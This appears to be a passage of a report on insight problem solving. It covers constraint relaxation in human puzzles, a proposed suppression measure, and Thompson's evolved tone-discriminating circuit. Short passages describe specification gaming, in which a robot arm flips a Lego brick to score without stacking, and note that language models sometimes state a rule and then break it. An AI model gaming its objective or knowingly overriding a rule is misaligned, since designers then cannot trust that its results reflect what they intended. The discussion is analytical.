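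The participants then saw the solution, waited half an hour and tried the other version. Of those who had started with three lines, 42% solved the four-line puzzle, but starting with four lines did not help with three. Ormerod and colleagues argue that relaxing a constraint should have helped in both directions. They also concede that their results have a possible Gestalt explanation, in which three lines suggest three rows of dots and four suggest the sides of a square. They reply that most attempts stayed within the dots in every version, so the changes did not remove a perceptual constraint, "if indeed one was ever in place". This reply is weak because a strong perceptual constraint would also keep most attempts within the dots.

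A better test is to draw the first line for people. MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle found that people did better when that line stayed inside the square than when it left it. If the square were the obstacle, a line that leaves it should have been a valuable clue. Their account can explain the result, because some inside lines make people fail sooner. After a diagonal, for example, a solver who keeps to the dots falls short at the third line.

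The search does not by itself explain why people stay inside the square. A line through three dots gains three whether it stops at the last dot or runs past it, so a preference for crossing dots gives no reason to stop. In *Modelling insight*, Ormerod, Rusconi and colleagues turned the account into a computer simulation, which needs the further assumption that lines can at first begin and end only at dots. They attribute this to *minimisation*, a tendency to represent no more of a problem than progress seems to require. When no line meets the criterion, the program relaxes minimisation, compares the lines it has drawn, and uses properties such as their length to propose a longer one. Like people, it solved the nine-dot problem in fewer than 5% of runs. It had little trouble with a 13-dot version whose solution needs no turn in empty space.

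The rival account replaces one held constraint with another, minimisation. This one requires no belief about squares or about what the rules allow, but failure still has to weaken it before the solver can succeed. The programmers also wrote the simulation's starting representation by hand, so we cannot learn from the simulation where people get theirs.

### Several obstacles at once

Kershaw and Ohlsson came to a similar view from the other side of the debate. They suggest that people are fairly willing to extend a line beyond the figure but reluctant to *turn* where there is no dot, which would explain why telling people they may leave the square helps so little. To test this, they gave 30 students practice puzzles that required either turns in empty space or crossing lines. Nineteen of the 30 then solved a variant of the nine-dot problem, compared with 11 of 30 who had no practice. The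 benefit was concentrated among students who got most of the practice puzzles right, of whom 17 out of 19 solved the variant, but these students may have been better at dot puzzles to begin with.

The original puzzle was much more resistant to help. In *The Fallacy of Single-Source Explanations*, Kershaw, Ohlsson and Coyne found that 12 of 80 people solved it after practice in turning away from dots, compared with one of 80 after practice in turning on dots. When people were taught the shape of the solution without being told what it was for, seven of 60 solved the puzzle, compared with one of 60 who learned an irrelevant shape. The researchers then combined the two kinds of practice and told people that they would need the shape, had to draw outside the dots and had to turn in empty space. Even with all this help, only 40% solved it. Kershaw and colleagues reasonably conclude that the puzzle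 has several sources of difficulty, so removing one leaves the others in place.

The same experiment provides some of the better evidence that the square matters. Twelve of the 30 people who received the full training on the nine-dot problem never drew a line outside the dots. When the researchers shifted the top row one place to the right, which breaks up the square but leaves the shape of the solution unchanged, only two of 30 stayed inside. The shift also changes which lines cross the most dots, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the square, but it is hard to believe from these results that the way people see the figure has no effect.

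Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich combine the two theories. In their model, people search before an impasse and have to search again after it, because the change of representation that ends the impasse can leave them with far more possibilities. In the nine-dot problem, someone who realises that a line may end anywhere on the paper has a nearly infinite number of lines to choose from and needs a good search method to find the right ones. In *The dynamics of search, impasse, and representational change provide a coherent explanation* (2014), they found that hints about the solution's route and turning points led people to change their representation sooner and solve the problem more often.

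*Insight and search in Katona's Five-Square problem* tested the combined model more directly. Sixteen sticks form five squares in a symmetrical figure, and the solver has to move three sticks to leave four squares. The difficulty is that one square has to stand apart from the others. One hint showed which stick to move, and another showed where a stick should go. Neither had much effect alone. With both hints, 28 of 41 people solved the problem when the hints came in one order and 31 of 42 when they came in the other, compared with 18 of 42 people given no hints. Another 42 people were given the reverse problem, turning four squares into five, and all of them solved it. It took the same number of moves, but they did not have to break up a figure. They may also have found it easier to see where the sticks belonged, since they were completing a tidy pattern.

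Short-sighted search may explain much of the difficulty of the nine-dot problem but very little of the difficulty of matchstick problems. In *Heuristics and representational change in two-move matchstick arithmetic tasks*, Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich (2006) gave 120 people equations that needed two moves. In IX = IV − III, the sides differ by eight, and a first move to IX = VI − III reduces the difference to six. In IV = III − III, every available change to a numeral increases the difference. Someone who always picks the move that seems to bring the goal closer should find the second equation harder. But whether a first move could reduce the difference had minimal effect on solution rates, whereas the assumptions a person had to give up had a strong effect.

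Recent work raises the different question of what people change when they restructure a problem. Macchi, Inglese and Caravona (2026), in *Does Physical Interaction with Insight Problems Really Affect the Solution Rate?*, treat an insight problem as a misunderstanding between the person who sets it and the person who solves it. They gave 59 students the matchstick equation I = II + II on paper. When it was printed in plain strokes, 14 of 30 students solved it (47%). When it appeared as a photograph of real matchsticks, with one stick of the plus sign lying across the other, 23 of 29 did (79%). The photograph did not change the rules of arithmetic, but it showed that the plus sign is made of separate sticks. This suggests that some students who saw the printed version were willing to change an operator but did not see how.

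The answers of six students who saw the printed version support this reading but also weaken the headline result. These students changed the equals sign to a "does not equal" sign, which the researchers marked wrong. They had plainly given up the assumption that operators must stay as they are. If we count them with the solvers, 20 of 30 altered an operator, and the gap between the groups shrinks to 67% against 79%.

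### Constraints that weaken by degrees

Knoblich and colleagues say that failure weakens constraints, but they don't say how. Hiroaki Suzuki proposes a mechanism in *Emergent Nature of Cognitive System for Problem–Solving*, and it closely resembles the way many machines learn. His example is the T puzzle, in which people arrange four flat pieces into the shape of a T. Adults usually take 20 to 30 minutes to solve it, though it looks easy. The difficulty comes from a five-sided piece with a notch. Most people make two mistakes with it: they lay it parallel or at right angles to the edge of the table, and they try to fill the notch with another piece.

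In Suzuki's *dynamic constraint relaxation*, a constraint is a set of competing tendencies with different strengths. The probability of choosing tendency *i*, whose strength is hᵢ, is

Pᵢ = exp(β·hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β·hⱼ)

where β sets how strongly the solver favours the leading tendency. After an attempt, the solver compares the result with an image of the goal. If E is the size of the mismatch and γ is a learning rate between 0 and 1, each tendency behind the attempt weakens:

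hᵢ ← hᵢ − γ · Pᵢ · E

Suppose a solver can place the piece in the usual way, with a strength of 3, or in an unusual way, with a strength of 0, and let β = 1, γ = 0.5 and E = 1. The solver starts with a 5% chance of trying the unusual placement. After six failures with the usual one, that chance is about 38%. The solver has learned nothing in favour of the unusual placement, and its probability rises only because the two probabilities must add up to one. On this account, the relaxation is gradual, and the solution feels sudden because the solver happens to choose the right tendencies together.

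The evidence is mixed. Suzuki divided people's attempts into four equal phases. Unusual placements of the notched piece made up 6%, 19%, 13% and 46% of attempts in successive phases. Most of the increase came in the last phase, the only one that differed reliably from the others. The share of attempts that left the notch unfilled did not change significantly, going from 40% to 47%. Hints, however, worked far better than they do with the nine dots. Seven of nine people solved the puzzle within 15 minutes when told not to lay the piece in the usual way, and so did seven of eight when told not to fill the notch, compared with about 20% of people without a hint. These groups are small, but the results are what one would expect if the assumptions are the main obstacle in this puzzle.

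Suzuki notes that reinforcement learning often uses the same kind of relaxation mechanism. An agent's policy commonly uses the same formula for its probabilities. One difference is that failure always weakens the tendency behind it in Suzuki's solver, while under the REINFORCE rule an attempt that earns no reward leaves the policy unchanged. Under that rule, failure weakens a tendency only if it earns a negative reward or if the program subtracts a typical reward from each result.

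The starting strengths of the constraints also come from different sources. Someone trying the T puzzle has spent a lifetime lining things up with the edges of tables. A policy that starts from random numbers may have preferences, but they don't come from experience of what people usually do. Suzuki's solver also judges success by measuring the mismatch against their own idea of a T, whereas the agent receives a number that a designer chose. If insight involves only gradual relaxation under error, then relaxing a constraint is nothing special, and a machine could do it if it had the constraint to begin with.

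### Blind variation and selective retention

Campbell's 1960 theory treats creative thought in general as a form of trial and error. It requires a way to produce variations, a consistent way to select among them, and a way to keep those selected. Campbell called the variations blind only if a correct attempt is no more likely than an incorrect one, and no more likely late in a series than early. In addition, no attempt may use the direction of the previous error to correct it. Campbell accepted that people take short cuts, but argued that a reliable short cut is itself knowledge, which earlier blind trials must have produced.

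Suzuki's solver does not quite meet that standard, because the right placement becomes more likely as failures accumulate. However, the solver does not use the direction of its errors. A mismatch with the T makes it less likely to repeat the last attempt but does not indicate what to try instead.

Simonton later made blindness a matter of degree. Each idea has an initial probability *p*, a usefulness *u* and a value *v* for how much the person already knows about that usefulness, all between 0 and 1. An idea's sightedness is *p* × *u* × *v*, and its blindness is one minus that product. For someone stuck on the nine-dot problem, the useful lines that turn in empty space have a very low *p*, and the lines the person keeps drawing have a high *p* but a *u* of zero. All the products are close to zero, so by Simonton's measure the person is almost completely blind, even though a strong constraint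 makes the search far from random. Blindness in this sense means that a searcher's preferences do not match what is useful. A blind searcher can still hold a constraint, so human insight could be blind search and still relax one.

The main objection is that people's ideas are often guided. Kronfeldner argues that what people know about a problem directs the hypotheses they form, so their variation is not undirected in the biologist's sense, and that a theory loose enough to allow for this becomes trivial. The other experiment by Macchi and colleagues illustrates such guidance. They asked 87 students to make four equal triangles from six pencils, which is possible only by building a pyramid. Of the 45 students of science, technology, engineering or mathematics, 21 solved it, compared with five of the 42 other students. Almost all of the first group saw within minutes that four triangles have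 12 sides, so each of the six pencils has to serve as a side of two triangles. They could therefore describe part of the solution before finding it, and they had a reason to favour flat arrangements less. Handling real pencils, which gives more scope for trial and error, made no significant difference.

Campbell could reply that the students' geometry came from somebody's earlier trials. Perhaps it did, but that makes the development of geometry blind, not the thinking of a student who uses it. The objection to Campbell is convincing for problems like this one, but less so for the nine-dot problem, where few people can say anything useful about the solution until they have it.

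### Constraints that come from searching

A search can also create a new obstacle. Öllinger, Fedor and colleagues (2016), in *Insight into the ten-penny problem*, asked 120 people to arrange ten pennies in five rows of four. The solution is a five-pointed star, with pennies where the lines cross. Without a hint, 10% of people solved it. Hints to think about lines, or about lines and their crossings, did not significantly raise that rate, but a hint that each line should cross the others exactly four times raised it to 72%. As with the nine dots, giving up the wrong assumption was not enough without a way to search the new possibilities.

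People who failed also varied their approach less. They changed strategy on 43% of attempts, compared with 59% for those who succeeded, and a third of the people without a hint worked with single pennies until the end. Öllinger and colleagues suggest that repeating an unsuccessful method can turn it into a habit that blocks alternatives. In Suzuki's equations, by contrast, each failure makes repetition less likely. The experiment cannot show that repetition caused the failures, because people with no other ideas would also repeat themselves. But if the suggestion is right, people acquire some constraints during the search, much as an optimizer can settle on a solution that no small change improves.

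The first premise of the four-step argument therefore needs to be weaker. Insight usually involves relaxing a held constraint, but that is not all it involves. On the nine-dot problem, the constraint may be a general search habit rather than a belief about what the rules permit, and the person still has to search for a solution after relaxing it. A machine could have a similar habit and escape it in a similar way, so the claim that only people relax constraints fails.

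The constraints still differ in what they are about. The person solving the matchstick puzzle starts with an assumption about equations that other people share, including the person who set the puzzle. Sims's program could have become stuck on one body shape and later abandoned it, but this would not have given it Sims's assumption about how creatures move.

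## What it takes for a search process to hold a constraint

People say someone "thought outside the box" whenever a solution breaks an assumption, no matter who made the assumption or why nobody had tried the solution before. The phrase covers at least five situations, and only one fits the insight model.

Take a padlock with four wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. The owner assumes that nobody will try a code beginning with zero, because ordinary numbers don't begin that way. Of the 10,000 possible codes, 1,000 do. Five searchers set out to open the lock:

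- **Excluded.** A program counts upwards from 1000 to 9999. It cannot produce 0427, however often it runs.
- **Suppressed by a held constraint.** A person shares the owner's habit of thinking about numbers and tries a leading zero once in 80 attempts, instead of once in ten. After enough failures, the habit may weaken.
- **Rare or hard to reach.** A program starts at 5555 and turns one wheel by one notch per attempt. It needs at least five moves to reach a leading zero, simply because those codes are far from where it started.
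- **Freely available.** A program draws codes at random from all 10,000, so one in ten begins with zero.
- **Forbidden.** The owner has told a house guest not to try codes beginning with zero, because they set off an alarm. The guest can obey, or can break the rule while knowing that it still applies.

The owner might be equally surprised whichever of the last four searchers opened the lock with 0427, but only the person with the habit would have relaxed a constraint. The random program never held one. The guest overrode a rule, as language models sometimes do when they state a rule and then break it. The counting program could not reach 0427 through its own search; a programmer would have to rewrite it.

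*Heuristics and semantic spaces for the analysis of students' work*, a paper on mathematics teaching, makes a related distinction between a problem's *effective space*, which its real constraints determine, and the *semantic space* that a solver explores after interpreting the problem. The semantic space may be smaller than the effective one, as when a solver avoids leading zeros that the problem allows, or larger, as when a solver overlooks a rule. The semantic space determines which candidates a solver considers, but explaining relaxation also requires some account of how likely the solver is to try them.

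### A measure of suppression

Let V be the candidates that break the assumption, and let q(V) be the chance that the searcher tries one of them next. Let u(V) be the same chance for a matched searcher, which has the same encoding, available moves and starting point but lacks the internal state that we suspect of being the constraint. Then

suppression = log₂[u(V) / q(V)] bits

This report introduces suppression to put people and machines on one scale; it is not an established quantity in psychology or computer science. A searcher holds a constraint against V if the suppression is positive, and has relaxed it if the suppression falls because that internal state changed. For the person with the padlock, u(V) is 1/10 and q(V) is 1/80, so the suppression is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Each bit halves the chance of trying a leading zero. The random program has a suppression of zero, and someone fond of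 codes like 0070 would have a negative suppression.

For the counting program, q(V) and u(V) are both zero because the matched searcher has the same encoding, so the ratio is undefined. This is appropriate because no internal state causes the codes to be missing. The same is true of the one-notch program on its first few moves.

The cause of a fall in suppression matters because q(V) can rise for reasons other than a relaxed constraint. If a friend hands the person a slip of paper with 0427 on it, the person will try that code without having changed any habit. The guest's rule may also produce positive suppression, which shrinks when the guest decides to risk the alarm, but the guest has not relaxed the rule because they still know it as well as before.

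Computer scientists already have measures of this general kind, but they usually compare a search with random choice. *The Famine of Forte* (Montañez, 2016) uses *active information*, the logarithm of how many times more likely a search is to hit its target than uniform random sampling is. A search that gains one bit does as well as random sampling from a space half the size, and a search that does worse than chance does as well as random sampling from a larger space. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky instead takes the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved and converts it to bits, so a one-in-a-million result counts as about 20 bits.

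Such measures need a default to compare against, which *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes as what we would expect if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. Uniform random choice is often the wrong default for measuring suppression, because it would mix the effect of a habit with everything else that makes V unlikely, including the encoding and the starting point. A solution that was only distant would then look suppressed.

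### The matchstick problem in numbers

The problem III = III + III gives a rough idea of the sizes involved. Take V to be the moves that turn the line into a tautology, of which there is one. Suppose that a solver has 100 possible moves and tries one per second, and that an unbiased searcher picks among them at random, with repeats. Then u(V) is 0.01, and the chance of success within the 300-second limit is

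1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

In Hamburg, at most half of the students solved their first problem of this type in that time. If their chance of success per try, q, was constant, (1 − q)³⁰⁰ was at least 0.5, so q was at most about 0.0023. The suppression is therefore at least log₂(0.01/0.0023), or 2.1 bits. In Montañez's terms, the students did no better than a random searcher with 433 moves to choose from.

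The failure rate comes from the experiment, but the number of moves, the speed and the constant chance are all invented. A hundred moves is fairly plausible, since the equation contains 13 sticks and each might have about eight places to go. The speed is more doubtful. With *n* tries and *N* moves, the bound is roughly log₂(*n*/*N*) + 0.53, so halving the speed or doubling the number of moves removes one bit. If people take five seconds over each move, they make only 60 tries, and a random searcher would fail more often than not. The students' failures would then be no evidence of suppression. But at one move per second, a random searcher that never repeated a move would be certain to succeed within 100 seconds, which makes the students look more constrained.

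The assumption of a constant chance is also doubtful. With q at 0.0023, only 7% of people should solve the problem within 30 seconds, but a quarter of the Munich participants did, so no single value of q describes that group. The result also varies between samples. In another experiment by Knoblich and colleagues, 61% of 18 people solved the problem type within five minutes, which gives a suppression of 1.7 bits under the same assumptions.

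The same experiment also allows a comparison that doesn't require guessing the number of moves. Another 16 people got a problem of the same type in reverse, in which they had to correct VI = III = III. The solution is to turn one stick of the second equals sign upright, which makes VI = III + III. This move is as rare as before, but it produces an ordinary sum, so neither school arithmetic nor the tautology constraint blocks it. All 16 solved it, in a median of 27 seconds, compared with 175 seconds for the usual direction. If both groups had a constant chance of success and worked at the same speed, the ratio of the medians gives a difference of log₂(175/27), or 2.7 bits.

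Even this comparison probably overstates the suppression. Someone who expects an equation to contain one equals sign will try to remove the other, so the habit that makes it hard to add a second equals sign makes it easier to remove one. Knoblich and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why people were slower on another problem with two equals signs, which required them to change a numeral and leave both signs alone. The habit therefore helped the 27-second group by an unknown amount, so that group's time is not a neutral baseline.

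### Four tests for a held constraint

Nobody can copy a person and delete one assumption, so in practice u(V) is hard to measure. But a held constraint should leave traces:

1. **Slower discovery.** If the chance per try is constant, each bit of suppression doubles the average wait for a member of V, so three bits make it eight times as long.
2. **Difficulty that follows scope.** A solution that violates a wide constraint should take longer than an equally rare one that violates a narrow constraint.
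3. **Faster discovery without the state.** Removing the suspected state should bring q(V) up to u(V), and should not help with problems whose solutions lie outside V.
4. **Transfer.** The state belongs to the searcher and not to one task, so once it weakens, other tasks that require breaking the same assumption should become easier.

The prediction about scope also needs Knoblich and colleagues' hypothesis that wide constraints are harder to relax. The others follow from the definition.

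The time a search takes to find a solution can rule out a constraint more easily than it can establish one. Feldt's search for aircraft-braking software found the overflow almost at once, so a constraint is unlikely to have suppressed it much. A slow search is ambiguous, because the solution may be rare rather than suppressed. The psychologists Kaplan and Simon held what Öllinger and colleagues call the "nothing special" view, that insight problems are hard only because the space of possibilities is huge or ill-defined. In *The complementary roles of knowledge and strategy in insight problem-solving*, Ormerod and MacGregor found that both prior knowledge and search strategy matter in a set of matchstick problems, so an assumption may explain only part of a long search.

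Comparing problems of different scope is more informative, because it can hold rarity roughly fixed. Every matchstick problem in Knoblich's experiments has a single solution that takes one move. If anything, rarity predicts the wrong order for two of them. VI = VII + I contains 12 sticks and I = II + II only nine, so a random searcher would have fewer moves to try on the second equation and should solve it sooner. People took about four times as long on problems of that second type, though some of this may be because it is hard to see the plus sign as two sticks. Knoblich and colleagues accept that their participants kept generating moves until one worked. They object that blind variation does not explain the order in which people think of the moves, and that this order makes one problem harder than another. Scope has no obvious meaning for a machine, so the test has to use people's ranking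 of the assumptions.

The strongest evidence comes from removing the suspected state, provided that the change has no other effects. As a control for the reversed matchstick problems, Knoblich and colleagues used the form with two equals signs for problems that require turning an X into a V. In that form, 69% of people solved them, against 61% in the usual form, which is not a significant difference. So the unusual form helped where the expected form of an equation had been the obstacle, rather than making every problem easier.

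The brain stimulation results are less specific. We can estimate the change in suppression from the stimulation that worked in Chi and Snyder's experiment without knowing how many moves people had, because u(V) cancels out when we compare two groups. On their hardest problem, the success rates were 60% with that stimulation and 20% with a sham current, which implies a difference of log₂[ln(0.4)/ln(0.8)], or 2.0 bits, if the chance of success per second is constant. But on an easier problem the success rates were 85% and 45%, a difference of 1.7 bits. Because the stimulation helped almost equally with both problems, it may have improved problem solving in general.

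The stimulation may also have weakened a constraint that affected both problems. Before the stimulation, everyone in Chi and Snyder's experiment worked through 27 problems solved by turning an X into a V, and a habit of looking for that move would make any other solution harder to find. Luft and colleagues gave no such training and found a benefit only on type C problems. That result fits the removal test better, though it is based on few solvers.

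Groups that lack a constraint can also differ in other ways. *One Function One Tool?*, a review of how children and animals learn about tools, describes a task in which children could get a ball out of a tube by using a bucket to pour in water. Six-year-olds found this hard, even when the experimenters made the bucket transparent or demonstrated the action. Seven- and eight-year-olds did better. According to the review, they also tried the wrong strategy first, but were better at dropping it and looking for another. A higher success rate therefore doesn't imply that a group started with less suppression.

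Transfer is easier to observe than to interpret. Knoblich and colleagues had 78 students in Chicago solve two blocks of matchstick problems, varying how closely the second block resembled the first. At least half did not solve their first type C problem, whose answer is a tautology, within five minutes. On the second, the median solution time was 6 seconds if the problem was identical and 19 seconds if both the numerals and their order had changed. Since similarity made only a modest difference, Knoblich and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to a changed representation. But students could still recognise each of these second problems by its three equal numerals. A better test would use a puzzle without matchsticks in which the answer is again a tautology.

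Transfer should also be limited to problems that share the constraint. Chi and Snyder report an earlier finding that after a series of 27 X-to-V problems, only 10% of people could solve one that required changing a plus sign into an equals sign. Practice at breaking up one symbol did not make people readier to change another, and may well have made them less ready. If solving one insight problem loosened assumptions in general, we would expect the practice to have helped.

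### Why a delay and a sudden solution prove little

Insight stories tend to describe a long period of failure followed by an abrupt solution. A search that has no constraint to relax can produce the same pattern. If 20 searchers each pick at random from 100 possible moves, only one of which is correct, about one searcher will still be without the solution after 300 tries. When that searcher finds the right move, an observer sees a long run of failures and then a sudden success, although nothing in the searcher has changed. The success is sudden because a one-move puzzle has no partial solutions, just as a four-digit padlock stays shut until all the digits are right.

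It would help to know whether a person's chance of success rises as failures accumulate, but group data can mislead. In Chi and Snyder's experiment, only the group with the helpful stimulation produced new solutions to the hardest problem after 150 seconds. For everyone else, the chance of success seems to have fallen with time. But the quick solvers finish first, and those still working have lower chances on average, so the group's success rate can fall even while each person's chance is rising.

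Evidence from before the solution is more useful. *Tracing Cognitive Processes in Insight Problem Solving* uses eye movements to infer which parts of an equation a person attends to and for how long, even if the person cannot report it. If attention shifted to the plus sign before anyone solved a type C problem, that would suggest the representation was changing, regardless of how the attempt ended. With a machine, we can often measure q(V) more directly. A program that chooses actions from a policy has to compute their probabilities, so we can read off q(V) at each step. For an evolutionary algorithm, we can stop the run, generate thousands of offspring from the current population and count how many belong to V.

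### Whether every bias is a constraint

A sceptic could object that this definition is far too broad, because any search that works favours some outcomes over others. Montañez, Hayase and colleagues (2019) prove a version of this in *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search*. They define bias as the difference between a search's average chance of hitting a target per query and the chance under uniform random sampling. Without bias towards a target, a search does no better at finding it than random sampling. For any search, the biases towards all possible targets of a given size add up to zero.

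The padlock illustrates the second result. The codes fall into ten equal classes by first digit, and a random searcher would try each class a tenth of the time. The person who avoids leading zeros has a bias of −0.0875 towards the class that starts with zero. If the other first digits are equally popular, the bias towards each of the other nine classes is about +0.0097, and the ten biases sum to zero. On this view, every searcher that does better than chance anywhere is "constrained" somewhere, so saying that a machine holds a constraint would tell us almost nothing about it.

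The theorem is correct, but not every bias is a held constraint. A held constraint must be a state that can change while the rest of the searcher stays the same. Sims's mutations favoured small adjustments over drastic ones, which biased the search against drastically different bodies. If that setting was fixed for the length of a run, the matched searcher had it too, and it made some bodies rare without contributing to suppression. Whether the setting could change depends on the period we consider, because Sims could have changed it between runs but the program could not change it during one.

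The bias also has to match the assumption. Suppose someone dislikes even digits and so rarely tries codes that begin with 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. If we measure only leading zeros, this person may show the same 3 bits of suppression as the person who thinks that numbers don't begin with zero. To tell them apart, we check the neighbouring classes. If codes beginning with 2 are just as suppressed, the person holds a constraint that overlaps with the owner's assumption, but not the assumption itself.

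By this definition, a population of simulated creatures that has settled on one kind of body can hold a constraint against other bodies. A bias in the search does not show that this constraint matches the designer's assumption, so one has to check each case.

### Mistaken constraints and intended ones

Even a machine that held the designer's assumption and then relaxed it would still differ from the matchstick solver, whose constraint was never part of the task. *Search and insight processes in card sorting games* calls such constraints "self-imposed" because prior knowledge leads people to represent the goal more narrowly than the instructions require. Whoever set III = III + III wanted the solver to drop the constraint and turn the plus sign into an equals sign.

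In specification gaming, the broken constraint is part of what the designer wanted. Krakovna and colleagues write that a fuller specification of the Lego task would have required the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. The designers wanted both conditions met but left them out of the reward.

A designer's "assumption" usually combines a belief with a wish. The Lego task's designers apparently believed that a high score would require stacking, and they wished for stacked bricks. When the arm flipped the red brick, it proved the belief false but gave no reason to abandon the wish. Calling the flip an insight suggests that the broken constraint was a mistake that everyone is better off without, which is true only of the belief. Since the designers held that belief, they were the ones searching too small a space, if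 anyone was, and they may have had an insight when they saw what the arm had done.

AlphaGo's Move 37 was closer to the matchstick case in this respect. It violated what experts believed about good play, but the aim was to win, and nobody wished to rule such moves out. Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and the flipped brick at opposite ends of a spectrum, and we can tell the two ends apart by whether a solution violates a belief or a wish. This test is not the objective criterion that they say is missing, because applying it requires knowing what the designer wanted.

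People break intended constraints too. The six students who wrote a "does not equal" sign in the experiment by Macchi and colleagues broke a constraint the researchers cared about, that the result be an equation. Knoblich and colleagues' rules require only "a correct arithmetic statement", which an inequality arguably is. *Anodal transcranial direct current stimulation of the right anterior temporal lobe* avoided the problem by telling participants in advance not to use the signs for "not equal", "less than" and "greater than". The experimenters changed the specification, as Sims did with his falling creatures.

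Whether a searcher holds a constraint is therefore separate from whether the designer intends it. The five-year-old with the music stick did not hold the constraint, and the task did not include it. Krakovna and colleagues compare specification gaming to a student who copies homework to get the right answers. Such a student normally knows what the teacher wants and overrides it. Sims intended the constraint that his creatures broke, but as far as one can tell from the parts of the program, none of them held it. His assumption was probably part belief and part wish, and he had little reason to separate the two until the first tower fell over.

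## Evolutionary search that never represented the designer's assumption

Sims never wrote down his assumption about how a creature should move, so it is hard to be certain that nothing in his program represented it. Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, produced a clearer case in the mid-1990s when he evolved an electronic circuit that broke a basic rule of digital design, on a chip whose makers had relied on that rule.

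### Why digital designers want transistors fully on or off

A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies its input so strongly that the output nearly always settles at one of two voltages, which engineers call 0 and 1. While the gate is switching, its output passes through the voltages in between. Digital designers follow the rule that these in-between states must not affect what the circuit does. They usually enforce this rule with a clock, a regular pulse that keeps each part of the circuit from using the gates' outputs until they have settled.

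*Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, 1995) explains why people need the rule. An engineer who thinks of transistors as on/off switches can ignore everything else about them, but the finished circuit will work only if the real transistors behave like switches. Without that simplification, the engineer would need equations for the electrical interactions of every piece of metal and silicon on the chip, at every stage of the design. An evolutionary algorithm doesn't need the simplification because it configures the chip and measures the result, rather than predicting what the circuit will do.

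The engineer holds the on/off rule as a constraint, but a sensible one. The matchstick solver is better off without the belief that a plus sign stays a plus sign, but an engineer who merely gave up the on/off rule would face a far larger set of circuits with no way to reason about them.

### Telling two tones apart

Thompson's circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one. Ideally, its output would go to 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. This is trivial with a clock or external timing components, but Thompson allowed neither. A single gate responds within about five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts 100,000 nanoseconds. The gates therefore had to interact to produce behaviour thousands of times slower than any one of them. Thompson reports in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) that many people thought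 this would be impossible.

The hardware was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that a computer can turn into a different circuit by loading a new string of bits. It had 64 rows of 64 cells, and Thompson used 100 cells in one corner. Eighteen bits determined what each cell computed and what it passed to its four neighbours, so a genotype was a string of 1,800 bits. The number of possible strings has 542 digits.

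The algorithm was fairly ordinary:

1. It began with 50 random strings.
2. It loaded each string onto the real chip and played ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, in random order. An electronic integrator added up the output voltage over each tone.
3. It scored the circuit by how much its average output differed between the two frequencies.
4. It copied the best string unchanged and filled the other 49 places with offspring, favouring parents of higher rank. It combined two parents 70% of the time and changed an average of 2.7 bits per string.

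The score was proportional to

| k₁ · Σ V(1 kHz) − k₂ · Σ V(10 kHz) |

where each sum adds the integrator's readings for the five tones of that frequency, and k₁ and k₂ are constants. A circuit that always outputs 5 volts gets nothing, because the two sums cancel.

Before adopting this measure, Thompson scored only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates 0 from 1, and those experiments failed. Thompson's explanation is that the search needs a path of very small improvements. A test that distinguishes only two voltages does not reward a small step towards the right one. With the constants k₁ and k₂ both set to 1, circuits that merely connected the input to the output got a small positive score, because the equipment read the two tones slightly differently. Such circuits are useless and should score zero, but the search got stuck on them. Constants that differ by only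 0.7% cancelled the effect.

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| First | A constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | A copy of the input, with a very fast ripple on the high parts |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, still a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz, high for 10 kHz with rapid glitches |
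| 3,500 | Correct, apart from infrequent spikes |
| 4,100 | Correct, with no visible spikes |

Between generations 1,400 and 2,800, the best circuit switched which tone produced a high output. The score depended only on the size of the difference between the outputs for the two tones, so the switch did not lower it. Thompson let the run continue to generation 5,000. The whole run took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent testing circuits for five seconds each.

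The ripple at generation 220 was faster than the chip's gates can switch between 0 and 1, so the output hovered a little below the normal high voltage, in the region that digital designers avoid. At five seconds per circuit, 220 generations take about 15 hours, so the search broke the designers' rule within a day. It then needed about another 11 days to solve the task. If something in the search had suppressed rule-breaking circuits, we would expect a delay before they appeared, but most of the search time came after they appeared.

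### What the circuit used

To see how the final circuit worked, Thompson first traced every path by which a cell could affect the output. This ruled out about half of the cells. A program then forced randomly chosen cells to a constant value, one at a time, and kept each change that did no harm. None of the remaining 32 cells could be held constant without making the circuit worse.

Some of those 32 cells had no connected path to the output. Fixing one of them badly damaged the circuit's performance, even though no other cell used the value it computed. Thompson suggests that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling, but the experiment did not establish which.

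The circuit's performance also depended on its position on the chip. When Thompson loaded the final population onto a different part of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and after 100 more generations the population again contained a perfect circuit. Temperature also affected the circuit, because its timing depended entirely on the physical properties of its components. It worked perfectly across the range of about 10°C to which the population had been exposed during the run. The output for one of the tones briefly flickered to the wrong voltage when a light bulb heated the chip to 43°C, or when the laboratory windows were open on a cool evening.

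Lehman and colleagues' retelling goes slightly further than what Thompson reported in 1997. They write that the circuit worked only at the laboratory's specific temperature and exploited the manufacturing quirks of one particular chip. Thompson reported small errors outside a 10°C range and had moved the circuit only within the same chip, although he expected trouble on others.

That sensitivity reveals another assumption that was missing from the search. Engineers take for granted that a circuit should work on any chip of the same model, in a warm or cool room. Thompson tested candidates on only one chip, at whatever temperature the room happened to be. Like Sims, he planned to add the missing requirement to the test, in his case by testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures.

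### Who relaxed the constraint

Thompson says of the on/off rule that evolution "does not 'know' that this was the intention of the designers". Yet Thompson and colleagues also write that an evolutionary approach "makes possible the relaxation of several constraints". Engineers often use "relaxation" to mean dropping a requirement from a problem, whereas the matchstick solver's assumption weakens during the attempt. In the tone experiment, the rule was already absent when the first random string reached the chip.

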